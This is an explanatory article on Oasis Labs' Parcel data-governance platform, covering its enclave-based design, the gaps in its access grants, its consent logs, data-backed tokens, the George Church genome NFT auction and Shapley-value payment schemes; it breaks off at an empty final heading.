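# Oasis Labs' Parcel platform: data governance and data tokenization

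## What Parcel was and what Oasis Labs promised

Parcel was a data-governance service for software developers that the Californian company Oasis Labs offered from 2020. A developer whose app handled sensitive records, such as genomes or bank statements, could use Parcel to store them in encrypted form, set rules for who could use them, analyse them inside protected hardware, and log each access. Developers reached the service through a web interface that any program could call, or through a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made package of client code. According to Oasis Labs' *Developer Documentation*, people whose data was stored could use a web app called Steward to see how applications had used their data and control access to it.

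Oasis Labs presented Parcel as a working part of a larger economy in which people hold rights over the data they generate and earn money from it. Much of that money was to come from data tokenization, which attaches data and a usage policy to a tradable token. Whoever holds the token gets the access the policy allows.

### The company, the foundation and the network

Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Oasis Labs in 2018 and became its chief executive. She researches computer security and machine learning. On 9 July 2018 the company announced that it had raised $45 million. Its press release named a16zcrypto (the cryptocurrency fund of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz), the venture firm Accel and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among its backers (Oasis Labs, 2018). SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain startup Oasis Labs raises $45M for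 ‘privacy-first’ cloud* (2018) reported more than 70 investors.

*A16z Leads $45 Million Raise for Blockchain Startup Oasis Labs* (De, 2018) reported that the round was a private token pre-sale, in which investors paid in advance for the tokens of a blockchain that the company had not yet opened to the public. Their return therefore depended at least partly on demand for the token, and a data product was one of several ways to create that demand. The 2018 announcement did not mention Parcel. The company was then promising a general cloud-computing platform with built-in privacy that would rival Amazon Web Services.

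Parcel was a product of the company Oasis Labs. Its usage policies and access records sat on a blockchain called the Oasis Network. The Oasis Foundation is a non-profit that awards grants and coordinates the network's community. It describes itself as independent of Oasis Labs in Oasis Network's *The Genesis of the Oasis Foundation*, but in practice their roles overlapped somewhat. Oasis Labs did much of the network's core development, according to Oasis Network's *A Beginner’s Guide to Oasis*, and the Foundation announced Parcel's public launch. Most of the early writing about Parcel therefore came from organisations that wanted the network to succeed.

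### Ledger, ParaTimes and enclaves

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The computers add new entries in blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so the other computers can detect if anyone alters an old entry. The Oasis Network uses proof of stake, which means that the computers that agree on new blocks, called validators, put up a deposit in the network's own token, ROSE.

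Applications run on ParaTimes rather than on the ledger itself. ParaTimes are separate computing environments that work in parallel, each with its own machines and rules, and send their results to the ledger. Oasis Labs built one, which Parcel used. To catch wrong answers, several machines in a ParaTime can run the same program while the validators compare the results. According to the network's white paper, Oasis Protocol Project's *The Oasis Blockchain Platform* (2020), a conventional design needs 3F + 1 machines to tolerate F faulty ones. The Oasis design usually needs only F + 1, because at least one of those must be honest, and its answer will differ from any wrong one. To tolerate ten faulty machines, for example, it would use 11 machines instead of 31. If the answers differ, a larger group runs the job again.

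None of this keeps anything secret, so Oasis Labs relied on secure enclaves, also known as trusted execution environments. A secure enclave is an area of a processor that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The enclave receives encrypted data and a program, decrypts the data, runs the program and encrypts the result before sending it out. Before any of that, the chip must prove to a remote party which code it is running, a step called remote attestation. A separate key manager releases the decryption keys only to enclaves that pass. This way of processing data is called confidential computing. The Oasis Labs design used SGX, Intel's secure enclave technology.

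According to the white paper, the ledger has "no direct support for confidential computing" and receives only a fingerprint of encrypted data from a confidential ParaTime. The blockchain can therefore make a record hard to alter, but it cannot keep the data confidential if an enclave leaks.

### Song's case for a "responsible data economy"

Song wrote in *Taking Responsibility for Data*, an essay setting out hopes for 2020, that users have "almost no control" over what happens to the data they generate. Companies share and sell people's precise locations, medical prescriptions, gene sequences and driving-licence records. In an interview summarised in Orchid's *Oasis Labs CEO Dawn Song on Building the Responsible Data Economy* (2020), Song also argued that people get very little of the value of their data.

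Song thought businesses were also doing badly out of this. Companies suffer breaches, pay more each year to comply with privacy law, and lose their customers' trust, while much useful data remains inaccessible. Her usual example was medicine, where hospitals hold records that could be used to train models to find better treatments, but researchers struggle to get access.

Ordinary property rights have not fixed this because data behaves unlike a house or a car. Song (2021) set out the differences in a July 2021 talk, *Towards Building a Responsible Data Economy*. Many people can use the same data at once without using it up. Nobody can take data back after handing over a copy. Data about one person can also reveal facts about another, as a genome reveals a good deal about a sibling. The usual protections do not help much. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage and in transit, but somebody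 has to decrypt it to use it. Removing names often fails too. Song cited the *New York Times* journalists who used a supposedly anonymous set of phone locations to follow a Secret Service agent guarding Donald Trump.

That leaves an owner with two poor choices: lock the data away, or give out a copy and lose control of it. Song proposed a third, which was to let other people compute on the data without receiving it. If that works, the owner can prevent further uses, and a ledger can record each use. The owner can also set a price for a single use, which is hard to do with a copy because the buyer can use it forever and pass it on. Song called this package of data and policy a "data asset".

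The argument is good, but it is stronger on control than on money. Preventing free copies lets an owner charge for data, but it doesn't guarantee a buyer or a price that makes selling one person's records worth the trouble. In the same talk, Song forecast that within ten years data trusts and similar bodies, which manage data on behalf of many people, would create value "orders of magnitude higher" than the existing data market. That forecast was about pooled data, so it gives little idea of what any single contributor would receive.

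Song favored hardware for its speed. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted or split between several parties, without requiring trust in a chip maker. But in the figures Song showed, one such method took about 550 seconds to classify a single image with a standard neural network, compared with 3 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Training a comparable network with a related method would have taken more than seven years. Keystone, an open-source enclave that Song and colleagues designed, added less than 0.6% to processor time on general benchmarks. That figure does not carry over to Parcel, because Keystone is not SGX, but the gap is wide enough to make the choice of enclaves understandable.

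### Machine learning, and the problems Song called unsolved

Song made bold claims about AI in 2018. She told De that developers could keep data private while they "perform training and inference directly in the smart contract," a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. In Data Center Knowledge's *Startup Oasis Labs Raises $45M for Cloud Platform on Blockchain Architecture*, she described patients contributing encrypted medical records to a contract that would train a model on them and enforce the terms of use. The article reported that doctors were already testing the platform.

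Song is more careful in the 2020 essay, describing secure computing and audit trails as things engineers can already provide, but then writing, "Greater challenges remain on the machine learning side." One was making differential privacy work at scale. Differential privacy adds measured random noise to a computation so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. Another was federated learning, which trains a shared model while each owner's data stays on their own machine.

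Enclaves do not remove the need for such methods, as Song's own research shows. She and her colleagues trained a language model on emails from the energy company Enron, which contained real credit-card and social security numbers. They extracted three of ten secrets in full just by querying the finished model. An enclave would have hidden the emails during training but would not have stopped this attack, because the leak was in the model's output. When the team trained the model with differential privacy, the attack failed.

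Some of the problems that Song left open in 2021 were legal and economic. Nobody had settled what data rights are or who holds them, the law offered no adequate framework, and there was no agreed way to divide the proceeds. Song's group had worked on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add on joining a project, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. It is the only rule that meets a certain set of fairness conditions. However, someone must still measure how useful the data is, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of contributors. Song also mentioned schemes that need no personal tokens, including collective bargaining by "data unions" and public data banks under government regulation.

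Oasis was less patient in its publicity. Eight months before that talk, *Oasis Mainnet*, Oasis Network's launch announcement for the full network, said that applications using tokenized data would ensure "each individual is fairly compensated for their data".

### From alpha to beta, 2020 to 2021

Parcel itself arrived in stages:

- Around October 2020, with a preliminary version of the network going live, Oasis Network invited developers to sign up for Parcel's alpha programme, an early test release. The first partners named alongside it included the genome-sequencing company Nebula Genomics, Binance and an unnamed Fortune 500 healthcare provider.
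- On 18 November 2020 the full network launched. Developers still had to apply for access to Parcel.
- On 29 April 2021 the Foundation announced the Parcel SDK for developers at large, together with a network upgrade, Cobalt. The announcement in Financial IT's *Oasis Network Announces First Major Mainnet Upgrade and Launches Parcel SDK* (2021) speaks simply of a launch. The parallel post, Oasis Network's *New Upgrades Let You Build More Powerful DApps*, is more exact: this was an "inaugural Beta release", a public test version.
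- On 25 May 2021 an outside report, CoinDesk's *Monetizing Genomic Data Is the Latest Use Case for NFTs* (2021), also described Parcel as "currently in beta".
- At the end of 2021 it was in beta still, according to Oasis Network's *Oasis 2021 Year in Review*. General availability of data tokenization appeared there among the plans for 2022.

That last item is hard to reconcile with the earlier publicity. Before the network launched, Oasis Network was promoting it as "A Platform for Tokenizing Data", and the October 2020 announcement described users earning rewards by "staking" their data, meaning committing it for applications to use. Yet *Blockchain, Data, and Tokens*, an undated Oasis Labs post apparently from 2021, lists storage, permissions and confidential processing as things Parcel does, and puts minting data tokens under "our new proposal". The 2020 posts mostly say what the network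 "can" enable, which is defensible as a statement about a design, but readers at the time could easily have taken it for an existing feature.

### Four claims

In the essays, announcements and documentation, Oasis Labs and its partners made four claims specific enough to check. A later Oasis Network post, *Partners and New Use Cases Help Fuel Rapid Growth*, lists all four as capabilities of Parcel.

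1. Users control how others use their data. They can set conditions, see requests and withdraw permission. George Church, the Harvard geneticist who co-founded Nebula Genomics, told CoinDesk that people would be able to license data temporarily "without forever giving it up". That can hold only where the other party never obtains a readable copy.
2. Data stays confidential during analysis, even from the operator of the machine. This is a claim about the enclave and about the programs allowed to run in it. As the Enron experiment showed, it does not cover what a result may reveal.
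3. A tamper-proof log records access. A ledger can protect an entry once somebody has written it. Whether every use of the data produces an entry is a separate matter, and it depends on the software around the ledger.
4. People benefit financially. In the version that Oasis Network gives, buyers of data-backed tokens gain the right to run particular analyses, "with monetary flows back to the data owners". Of the four, this one depends least on engineering, since it needs customers willing to pay.

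## How Parcel stored, shared and analysed data: the technical documentation

Three of those four claims (on control, confidentiality and logging) concern engineering, and Oasis Labs' developer documentation from around 2021 is detailed enough to check them. Most of its tutorials use the same two invented characters: Bob, an ordinary user, and Acme, a company that wants to use Bob's data in its app.

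### Uploading a document

Parcel treated any stored file as a "document", whatever its format. An app sent the file with a title and tags, and received an identifier. According to Oasis Labs' *Parcel (0.1.0)*, the reference for the web interface, the service encrypted each file with its own random key. Oasis Labs managed the storage that held the encrypted files. When somebody with permission requested a file, the service decrypted it and sent it to them.

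Encryption therefore happened after the file had left Bob's computer. This protected Bob if a thief copied the storage disks, but it protected him much less from whoever ran the service. The readable file passed through the service during both upload and download, and the reference does not state that either step took place inside an enclave.

An app needed only the lowest level of access, which Oasis Labs reserved for public data, to look up a document's creator, owner, size and descriptive details, such as its title. An app with that access could therefore have read a diagnosis in the title, even though Parcel encrypted the file.

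Every document had an owner, which Oasis Labs called an identity and which could represent a person, a developer or an app. Oasis Labs' *Uploading Data* explains that the uploader became the owner by default, but an app could also upload a file and name someone else as its owner. Only the owner could open the document at first, and only the owner could give others access.

Oasis Labs' *Managing User Data* demonstrates this with an example in which Acme uploads a document for Bob, tries to download it, and gets a "permission denied" error. The demonstration is slightly odd because Acme supplied the text and still has it. Bob's ownership limits what Acme can fetch from Parcel but doesn't affect copies Acme made before the upload. Many apps collect data from users before storing it anywhere, so those users' control depended on the app deleting its own copy.

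### Grants and their conditions

Bob lets Acme in by creating a grant. A grant names one identity, or "everyone", and usually a condition. It gives permission to read and, if Bob chooses, to delegate, meaning that Acme can pass its access on to others. Everyone further down such a chain loses access as soon as somebody revokes any grant above them. (A data-backed token was another way of passing on a grant, through a sale.)

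Oasis Labs' *Grants Language Specification* defines a small language for writing access conditions. It is based on attribute-based access control, in which a system judges each request by its circumstances rather than just looking up a name on a list. For each request, Parcel collected who was asking, at what time, and for which compute job, if any. Oasis Labs calls this information the access context. Parcel released the decryption key only if the access context satisfied the condition.

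| Part of the request | What a condition could refer to |
|---|---|
| Who | The identity asking for access |
| What | The ID, creator, owner or title of a document, or its tags; similar details for a database |
| When | The time of access |
| Which program | The job's image, and the file paths of its inputs and outputs |

An image here is a packaged program, together with the files it needs, in the format of the widely used Docker software. Its digest is a fingerprint calculated from its contents. A condition that combines a document, an image fixed by its digest, and a time window looks like this, with capitals standing in for the long identifiers:

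```
{
  $and: [
    { 'document.id':    { $eq: 'RECIPE_ID' } },
    { 'job.spec.image': { $eq: 'bash@sha256:DIGEST' } },
    { 'accessTime':     { $gte: '2021-06-01' } },
    { 'accessTime':     { $lt:  '2021-07-01' } }
  ]
}
```

All four clauses must hold, so whoever receives this grant can use one document, in a job that runs one exact version of one image, during June 2021. The digest specifies that version. If Bob writes only "bash", Parcel accepts whatever version is latest.

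The two time clauses rely on the usual meanings of `$gte` ("at or after") and `$lt` ("before"), but Oasis Labs' own definitions are muddled. The specification reverses `$gte`, saying it tests whether the value in the condition is greater than or equal to the actual value. Taken literally, its sample window of 1 to 5 January 2021 would admit no requests, because each would have to be made both on or before 1 January and after 5 January. The web reference defines `$gte` correctly but swaps `$gt` and `$lt`. The mistake is probably only in the text, since the examples make the intention plain, but it is an uncomfortable one in a language for access rules. Developers could at least test a condition before granting access, using Parcel's search function to see which documents the proposed grant would cover.

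### Counting the words in Bob's document

In Oasis Labs' *Running Compute Jobs*, Bob has a confidential recipe and wants to know how many words it contains, but does not know how to count them. Acme does. (Oasis Labs meant the word count as a stand-in for something harder.) The job runs as follows:

1. Bob uploads the recipe and creates a grant for Acme.
2. Acme writes a job specification. It names the image, "bash", a small Linux package that runs whatever commands it receives. It also lists the recipe as the input, a file called count.txt as the output, Bob as the output's owner, and a one-line command that counts words.
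3. Acme submits the job, and Parcel sends it to a worker, which is Parcel's job-running software inside a secure enclave. The worker proves to Parcel which image it is about to run. Parcel compares that, and the rest of the job's context, with Bob's grant before it releases the key.
4. The worker decrypts the recipe, presents it to the program as an ordinary file, and runs the command.
5. The worker uploads count.txt to Parcel as a new document. Acme learns its identifier but cannot open it. Bob downloads it and finds that the recipe has twelve words.

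If everyone follows the rules, Acme processes the document without seeing it or the result. Programs on Parcel read and wrote ordinary files, so existing Linux programs needed almost no changes to run there.

Oasis Labs evidently had machine learning in mind too. The sample job in the web reference predicts credit scores with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The job specification had fields for processor share and memory but none for graphics processors. The default allowance was 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours) of computing a month, which a developer could change. That would be enough to run a modest model over people's records, but hardly enough to train a large one.

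### What Bob's grant enforced

The grant in step 1 names only Acme and the recipe. It does not require Acme to run a job, so the recipe stayed private in the word-count example only because Acme chose not to download and read it. Oasis Labs' *Constraining Data Access*, the next tutorial in the series, confirms that Acme could have done so. Its code has Acme download the recipe under that first grant and prints a message that the success "was expected".

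The same tutorial then adds a second clause to the condition, requiring a job that uses the bash image. Acme's attempt at a direct download fails because it involves no job.

Oasis Labs describes Bob's change as extending the first grant, but the code creates a second grant and does not delete the first. The client methods that Oasis Labs lists include ways to create, fetch and delete a grant, but none to edit one. If any matching grant was enough to open a document, as the design implies, Acme could still have downloaded the recipe under the first one. The tutorial's result holds if Bob starts with only the narrower grant, but a developer who worked through the pages in order, on the same document, would have needed to delete the first grant.

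A bigger gap remains even with only the narrow grant in place. Bash runs whatever command it receives, and Acme writes the command. The condition language can refer to a job's image and to the paths of its inputs and outputs, but has no selector for the command. Acme could therefore keep the permitted image, replace the counting command with one that copies the recipe into the output file, and name itself as the output's owner. Fixing the image digest would not prevent this, since the copying job would use the same bash image. The second grant stopped Acme from downloading the recipe directly, but Acme could still obtain it by running a job, unless Parcel applied a further check that Oasis Labs did not document.

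Restricting the outputs would not have closed the gap either, because the output selectors covered file paths, not owners. As the submitter, Acme also chose which network addresses a job could contact. Parcel sensibly blocked all other traffic by default, but no selector let Bob limit Acme's list.

An image built for one purpose could protect Bob better. Every image on Parcel had to have an entrypoint, the program that starts first, and Oasis Labs explains that Parcel appended the submitter's command to it. If the entrypoint is bash, Acme's text runs as a command. If it is a word counter that treats the text only as a file name, Acme cannot turn it into a copying program. Someone Bob trusts would first have to read the program and consider the settings Acme could pass to it, and Bob would then have to specify the image by its digest. The specification quotes a clause from Oasis Labs' tutorial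 on custom images that identifies an image by name alone, "oasislabs/acme-derma-demo". A user who relies on such a clause is trusting whatever the publisher later uploads under that name.

Acme could make itself the owner of the count even if the word-counting program worked perfectly. Bob's grant could protect the recipe, but it could not keep the count for Bob alone unless the program encrypted it for him. Acme would also learn a little from outside the program, such as whether the job succeeded and how large the output was.

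The web reference supports this reading of the language. Its list of selectors is longer but still has none for the command, the network rules or the output's owner, and it marks every selector for a job's image, inputs and outputs as experimental. The two pages differ on rules about the worker, such as which machine may run a job. The specification lists these rules as future plans, while the web reference already includes a worker's identity and version as experimental selectors. Either way, Bob could not have counted on being able to require a particular worker.

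The mechanism that checked conditions looks sound in principle, and a careful developer could have used it to protect users. But the protection depended on details of the image that an ordinary user could not judge, and Oasis Labs' own introductory examples implemented that protection incorrectly or incompletely.

### Consent, logs and revocation in Steward

Bob writes his own grants in code, but few real users would, so Oasis Labs offered them Steward, the web app for managing their data. Oasis Labs' *Oasis Steward* explains that an app sends its users to a consent page, where they read a description and decide whether to join. When a user agrees, Steward creates a grant in the background that covers every document the user owns that carries the app's ID. Whoever uploads a document attaches that ID, so when Acme stored a document for Bob, Acme marked it for its own app. The user can then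 see and download those documents, read each one's access log, and revoke the app's access at any time.

The developer drafted the terms. An app came with "permissions", which were ready-made bundles of grants with one text for accepting and another for refusing. The sample acceptance in the web reference begins, "I allow Example App to use all of my data." Developers could not add permissions once an app was public, so they could not widen the terms after people had joined. Steward's documented functions let a user accept, refuse or revoke a permission, but not edit its conditions. Users had been promised that they could set conditions on the use of their data, but only those who could program were able to do so. The others got something closer to a phone's permission screen, with better records.

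Each log entry recorded the identity that opened a document and the exact time the access began. In the *Managing User Data* example, Acme downloads Bob's document twice, and the log has two entries 43 milliseconds apart. Parcel did not log refused attempts, so Bob could not tell whether anyone had tried to open his document and failed. He could learn more about analyses than about downloads, because a separate search listed the jobs that had used a person's documents.

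Keeping these records on the ledger made them hard to alter, but they did not include accesses that Parcel failed to record or anything that happened outside Parcel. In the tutorial, Acme downloads the data to a file on its own disk. The log would still contain only one entry if Acme then read that file repeatedly or sold it.

Revocation had the same limit. It stopped Parcel from releasing keys in future, but it could not recall a downloaded copy. It also did not affect the output of a finished job, which was a separate document with its own owner. If Acme had trained a model on Bob's records and owned the resulting file, Acme would have kept the model even if Bob had revoked every grant. A job that was already running could be stopped, but only "on a best-effort basis". The temporary licensing that George Church hoped for was therefore realistic for restricted jobs with carefully chosen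 outputs, but not for the read access that a grant gave by default.

### Where the design came from, and whom it required people to trust

Parcel's underlying design goes back to Ekiden, an academic system that Raymond Cheng, Fan Zhang, Jernej Kos, Song and colleagues described in *Ekiden* (2019). On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for running programs, every full participant repeats every computation in the open. In Ekiden, a few machines ran the programs inside enclaves, and the blockchain's participants only had to agree on the encrypted results. The prototype handled 600 times as many transactions per second as Ethereum's main network, with 400 times less delay and at a thousandth of the cost. These figures compare a research prototype with a busy public network that has since changed its design, and they cover only small blockchain programs, whereas Parcel ran ordinary Linux software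 on stored files.

Parcel used a blockchain but also relied on a central company, Oasis Labs, which ran the storage, the web interface, Steward and the login server. Anyone who controlled the login server could in principle have requested Bob's documents in his name, and the request would have passed every check on his grants. Parcel had its own ParaTime, but *Introducing the Cipher ParaTime*, the Oasis Protocol Foundation's 2021 announcement of a newer one, presents "fully decentralized node operators" as a feature that Cipher would bring. The Foundation did not describe Parcel's ParaTime in those terms.

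Bob also had to trust the image's author, since an enclave can prove which program is running but not that the program does what its author claims.

Parcel's promise that not even a machine's operator could see the data depended entirely on Intel's hardware, and it looks weaker now than it did in 2021. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: *Battering RAM* (Jesse De Meulemeester and colleagues), *WireTap* (Alex Seto and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Jalen Chuang and colleagues). Each showed that a person with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the memory encryption that enclaves on recent processors depend on. Two of the teams also recovered keys that chips use to certify the code they run. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave and request other people's data.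 Chip makers generally treat physical attacks as outside what these products defend against. That exclusion is a problem for a service like Parcel, because the operator is the party most likely to have physical access.

The Oasis Network replied that the attacks did not affect it. It said that its key manager and its main confidential ParaTime, Sapphire, ran on an older generation of SGX that encrypts memory differently, and that an attacker would also have needed a large deposit of tokens and the network's approval to join the machines that hold keys. Using older SGX hardware is a fair answer to these particular attacks, but it depends on staying with ageing machines. The deposit and approval requirements are arguably the better defence, since they limit who can reach the keys. Both points concern the network in 2025. Parcel's workers were an earlier system, and the compute tutorial mentions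 a secure enclave without naming a processor, so it is unclear whether the same attacks would have worked on them.

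## How data tokenization worked and whether it could pay people

In computer security, tokenization usually means replacing a sensitive value with a harmless stand-in. For example, a shop stores a random string instead of a customer's card number, and a separate, secure database records which card the string represents. This avoids passing the real number around. Oasis used the word for nearly the opposite purpose, to let people buy and sell access to data. Oasis Network's *Why Oasis?* describes the result as a "capsule of data + policies" that others can use for a fee.

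An ordinary Parcel grant names its recipient, whereas a data-backed token's grant goes to whoever holds the token, so selling the token sells the permission. Song had worked on something similar before Parcel existed. *A Demonstration of Sterling* (2018), by Nick Hynes, David Dao, David Yan, Song and others, describes a marketplace for private data where owners set their terms in blockchain programs and buyers use the data under those terms.

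### From minting to resale

Oasis Labs' *Minting and Trading Data-Backed Tokens* introduces the process through a problem in selling digital art. An artist doesn't want to release the full-quality file before getting paid, and a buyer doesn't want to pay without being sure of getting it. Normally a marketplace holds the goods in between. Parcel would do that job in software. Bob is now a painter, and Acme collects art:

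1. Bob mints a token on Parcel. It needs a supply (the number of units) and a grant for its holders. It contains no data yet.
2. While minting, Bob links the token to an NFT on Emerald, a ParaTime that runs programs written for Ethereum. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique entry on a blockchain that people can trade. Bob's must already exist, because Parcel will not create it.
3. Bob uploads the painting and names Parcel's "escrow identity" as its owner. This is an account that nobody can use. From then on, Bob can open the painting only if he holds the token.
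4. Bob attaches the painting to the token.
5. Acme acquires the NFT on Emerald.
6. To open the painting, Acme sends the NFT to a program called the bridge adapter, which locks it. While the NFT stays there, Acme's Parcel account holds the matching Parcel token, and Acme can download the file.
7. Acme unlocks the NFT, gets it back, and is free to sell it.

The escrow account stops Bob from selling the token and then withdrawing the painting. Only the NFT trades on Emerald. The file stays on Parcel because Emerald does not support confidential computing. But if Parcel stops running, the NFT is worth no more than a collectible.

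In the art example, Bob also runs a compute job that makes a low-resolution preview from the real file, so a buyer can judge the painting before paying. The tutorial's code leaves out this step and the promised exchange of money for access. According to one comment in the code, Acme already has the NFT because Bob sold it earlier and now wants to add value to it. According to a later comment, Bob creates the NFT and sends it to Acme after minting the Parcel token, which contradicts the rule that the NFT must exist first. The whole demonstration runs on Emerald's test network and is a quite convincing but incomplete sketch of a fair exchange.

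### Full download or selected analyses

Bob's grant has the condition "null", which gives the token's holder full access. Acme can therefore download the painting, keep the copy, and sell the NFT to somebody else, who can do the same. Art collectors may not mind, since many want the token itself and pay for NFTs of pictures that anyone can view for free.

A company that wanted the contents of a genome could buy a token like Bob's, download the file, resell the token, and perhaps recover most of what it paid. Each later buyer could do the same. The genome's owner would receive money from the first sale, but the tutorial shows no royalty on later ones.

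In *Partners and New Use Cases Help Fuel Rapid Growth*, Oasis described a much safer product to the public, in which buyers of these tokens "run select analyses" inside secure enclaves and never get the raw data. But Oasis Labs' tutorial, which lists "monetizing personal data" among the uses of data tokenization, demonstrates only the full-access kind.

Parcel's grant language could in principle produce an analysis-only token. Bob would replace "null" with a condition that requires a compute job running one exact version of one program, and he could add an end date. A buyer could then calculate a disease risk, for example, without being able to download the genome, and anyone who bought the token second-hand would get the same right. As with Bob's recipe, somebody would have to check that the program could not copy its input into its output. The results might still reveal something about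 Bob.

The escrow rules create another problem because anyone who holds a token's entire supply can dissolve the token and reclaim the data from escrow. Oasis Labs presumably meant this for owners who want their data back, but the rule as described covers any holder. If Bob mints a single unit and sells it, the buyer holds the entire supply and could become the owner of the file, and Bob's condition would no longer restrict them. Bob could avoid this by minting two units and keeping one, but the tutorial does not warn him to do so.

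Bob also loses much of his power to withdraw permission when he sells a token. Ordinary grants offered the revocable permission that Church described to CoinDesk, but Oasis Labs said it used the escrow account so that token holders would not have the data "pulled out from under them". The promises to the buyer and the data owner conflict, and the token design favours the buyer. Setting an end date before the sale was about the best Bob could do.

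### The auction of George Church's genome

In May 2021 Nebula Genomics, a Parcel customer, announced that it would auction Church's genome as an NFT. *Nebula Genomics Launches World's First Genomic NFT* (Pennic, 2021) reported that the sale would be on 10 June through AkoinNFT, the singer Akon's NFT platform. The highest bidder would get an artwork based on Church's genome and likeness, along with a token that encoded the location of the full genome file. Nebula would use Parcel to store and protect the file. Part of the profits would go to research on rare diseases.

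There was little left to protect, because Church had already released his genome through the Personal Genome Project, which he launched in 2005. It was the first genome made publicly available, together with his medical records, as Akst noted in an interview with him for *The Scientist*. Tangermann pointed out in *A Harvard Scientist Is Selling His Genetic Code as an NFT* that anyone could still download it for free. One scientist on Twitter offered to send people the link for $5.

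Nature's *How scientists are embracing NFTs* (2021) reported that Nebula postponed the genome auction, planned for 10 June, at the last minute "because the NFT and crypto markets have declined over the past week". Kamal Obbad, Nebula's co-founder and chief executive, said the company would wait for conditions to improve. Church and Nebula instead offered 20 NFTs of artwork based on Church's likeness, each with a discount on Nebula's sequencing service.

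Nine months later, in March 2022, *Even Scientists Are Flocking to NFTs* (Thomas, 2022) reported that the genome NFT was still not ready to mint and had no auction date. Yet an undated post from Oasis, apparently from around the same time, states that Nebula "issued a Data NFT" of Church's genome. Perhaps Oasis was counting the artworks, or a token that never went on sale. Nature's account is more reliable because it included an explanation from Nebula, and there is no sign that anybody bought the genome token. It is also unclear how many of the 20 artworks sold.

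We would not have learned much about the price of data from a sale anyway. Obbad expected the bidders to be collectors who wanted "a slice of history", according to WebMD's *Scientist Is Auctioning His DNA, Says You Could, Too* (2021). Nebula's reason for postponing fits that expectation, since demand from medical researchers would hardly have collapsed because cryptocurrency prices fell for a week. Yaniv Erlich, the chief science officer of MyHeritage, another genetic-testing company, told Nature that the plan was "a PR stunt", and Obbad himself described it in somewhat similar terms as "a good conversation starter".

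### What the buyer would have owned

Nebula offered the winner "proof of ownership of this genomic data". It is unclear what that would have meant. David Koepsell, who ran EncrypGen, a rival marketplace for DNA data, told WebMD that making an NFT of genomic data "doesn't give you any rights to the data". *Blockchains as a means to promote privacy protecting, access availing, incentive increasing* (Zarchi, Sherman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about NFTs in general, although it favours using them to sell genomic data. An NFT is a link to an object, and any rights to that object have to come from terms that somebody attaches to the token.

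Church's buyer would have owned a token and an artwork, and would have had whatever access Parcel's grant allowed to a genome file that was free elsewhere. Church said in SynBioBeta's *So You Want to Sell Your Genome As an NFT?* that an NFT allows sharing "with the intended party, not the whole world", but he had already made this genome public, so nobody could have promised the buyer exclusive use.

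The same article describes a seller of private genome data who has no legal means of stopping the buyer from using it however they like. Alex Pearlman, a bioethicist quoted there, thought of the sale more as a licence for research, with limits on what a drug company could do. Pearlman could not say what would happen to the licence if the company went bankrupt or was acquired. A written contract could settle such questions. Parcel's grants were not contracts, though they could block some uses by technical means.

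### The price of one person's data

Suppose that all of this worked, and Bob could sell analysis-only access to his genome with a sound contract behind it. The available figures suggest that he would not earn much:

- WebMD divided the $4.7 billion that the private equity firm Blackstone paid for the genealogy company Ancestry by its 18 million users, and got about $250 each.
- In a 2020 survey of more than 2,000 people by Forrest Briscoe and colleagues, which WebMD also reported, about half were willing to sell their genetic data, for an average of $95. Another 37.8% would not share it at any price, and 11.7% would give it to scientists for nothing.
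- Koplin, Skeggs and Gyngell (2022), in *Ethics of Buying DNA*, cite an estimate that a company might pay roughly $21.

The $250 comes from Blackstone's purchase of an entire business, and Blackstone told WebMD that it would not access users' DNA, so the figure is not really the price of a genome. The $95 is what people asked for, and buyers might not pay it. Of the three figures, only the $21 estimates an actual payment, and it is a single estimate. For comparison, Nebula was planning to charge about $1,000 to sequence a genome in early 2018, according to proto.life's *Blockchains Won’t Fix the Problem with Genomics*.

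That article also pointed out the main weakness in paying people with tokens. At the time, Nebula planned to use its own cryptocurrency, which people could spend only within its network, so the tokens would be worth little unless enough researchers wanted to buy access there. The article added that a genome is nearly useless to researchers without information about the person's health. To sell their genomes for a good price, people would therefore have to hand over their medical records too. Nebula's plan was closer to the analysis-only model than to the token in Oasis Labs' later tutorial. Obbad said researchers would "rent" the data, run code on it, and receive only the results.

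### Dividing the proceeds

Most uses of personal data, especially training a model, need records from many people. Somebody then has to divide the money. The Shapley value, which Song discussed in the 2021 talk, gives an exact answer. Let v(S) be the value of what a group S can achieve with its data. Person i's share, with n people in total, is

```
share(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all n! orders of [ v(S plus i) − v(S) ]
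```

where S is the group that joined before i in that order.

Take a model that scores 0.5 with no data, and 0.8 with data from A, from B, or from both. Their records are interchangeable, so whoever comes second adds nothing:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each earns 0.15, half of what either would earn alone. With a million interchangeable people, each would earn a millionth of the 0.3. But if C, who has a rare disease, has data that raises the score by 0.1 no matter who else has joined, C earns the full 0.1 in a group of any size. A fair rule would therefore pay most people very little. The example also fits Obbad's remark, reported by Tangermann, that a genome from a patient with a rare disease is worth more than one from a healthy person.

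The rule is also hard to compute. Ten people can join in 3,628,800 different orders, and a direct calculation may require training a model on every possible group. Ruoxi Jia, David Dao, Boxin Wang and colleagues, again including Song, proposed faster approximations in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2025), Jiachen Wang, Prateek Mittal, Song and Jia estimated each example's contribution during a single training run, with little extra computation. This makes the approach feasible for much larger models and removes what was probably the strongest technical objection to trying it.

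Cheating is harder to fix. If A registers the same data under two names, the 0.3 is split equally among three interchangeable contributors, so A collects 0.2 and B's share falls to 0.1. A buyer who had downloaded B's file could do the same with B's data. Someone also has to decide how many dollars an improvement of 0.3 in a model's score is worth, and find a customer willing to pay that much.

Neither Oasis Labs' token tutorial nor Oasis's post about its partners mentions the Shapley value or any other formula for dividing proceeds. In the tutorial, the seller gets whatever the buyer pays. Income from the Church artworks, which used his likeness, was to be shared among Church, the companies Nebula, Oasis Labs and AkoinNFT, and an unnamed charity.

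### Should personal data be property at all?

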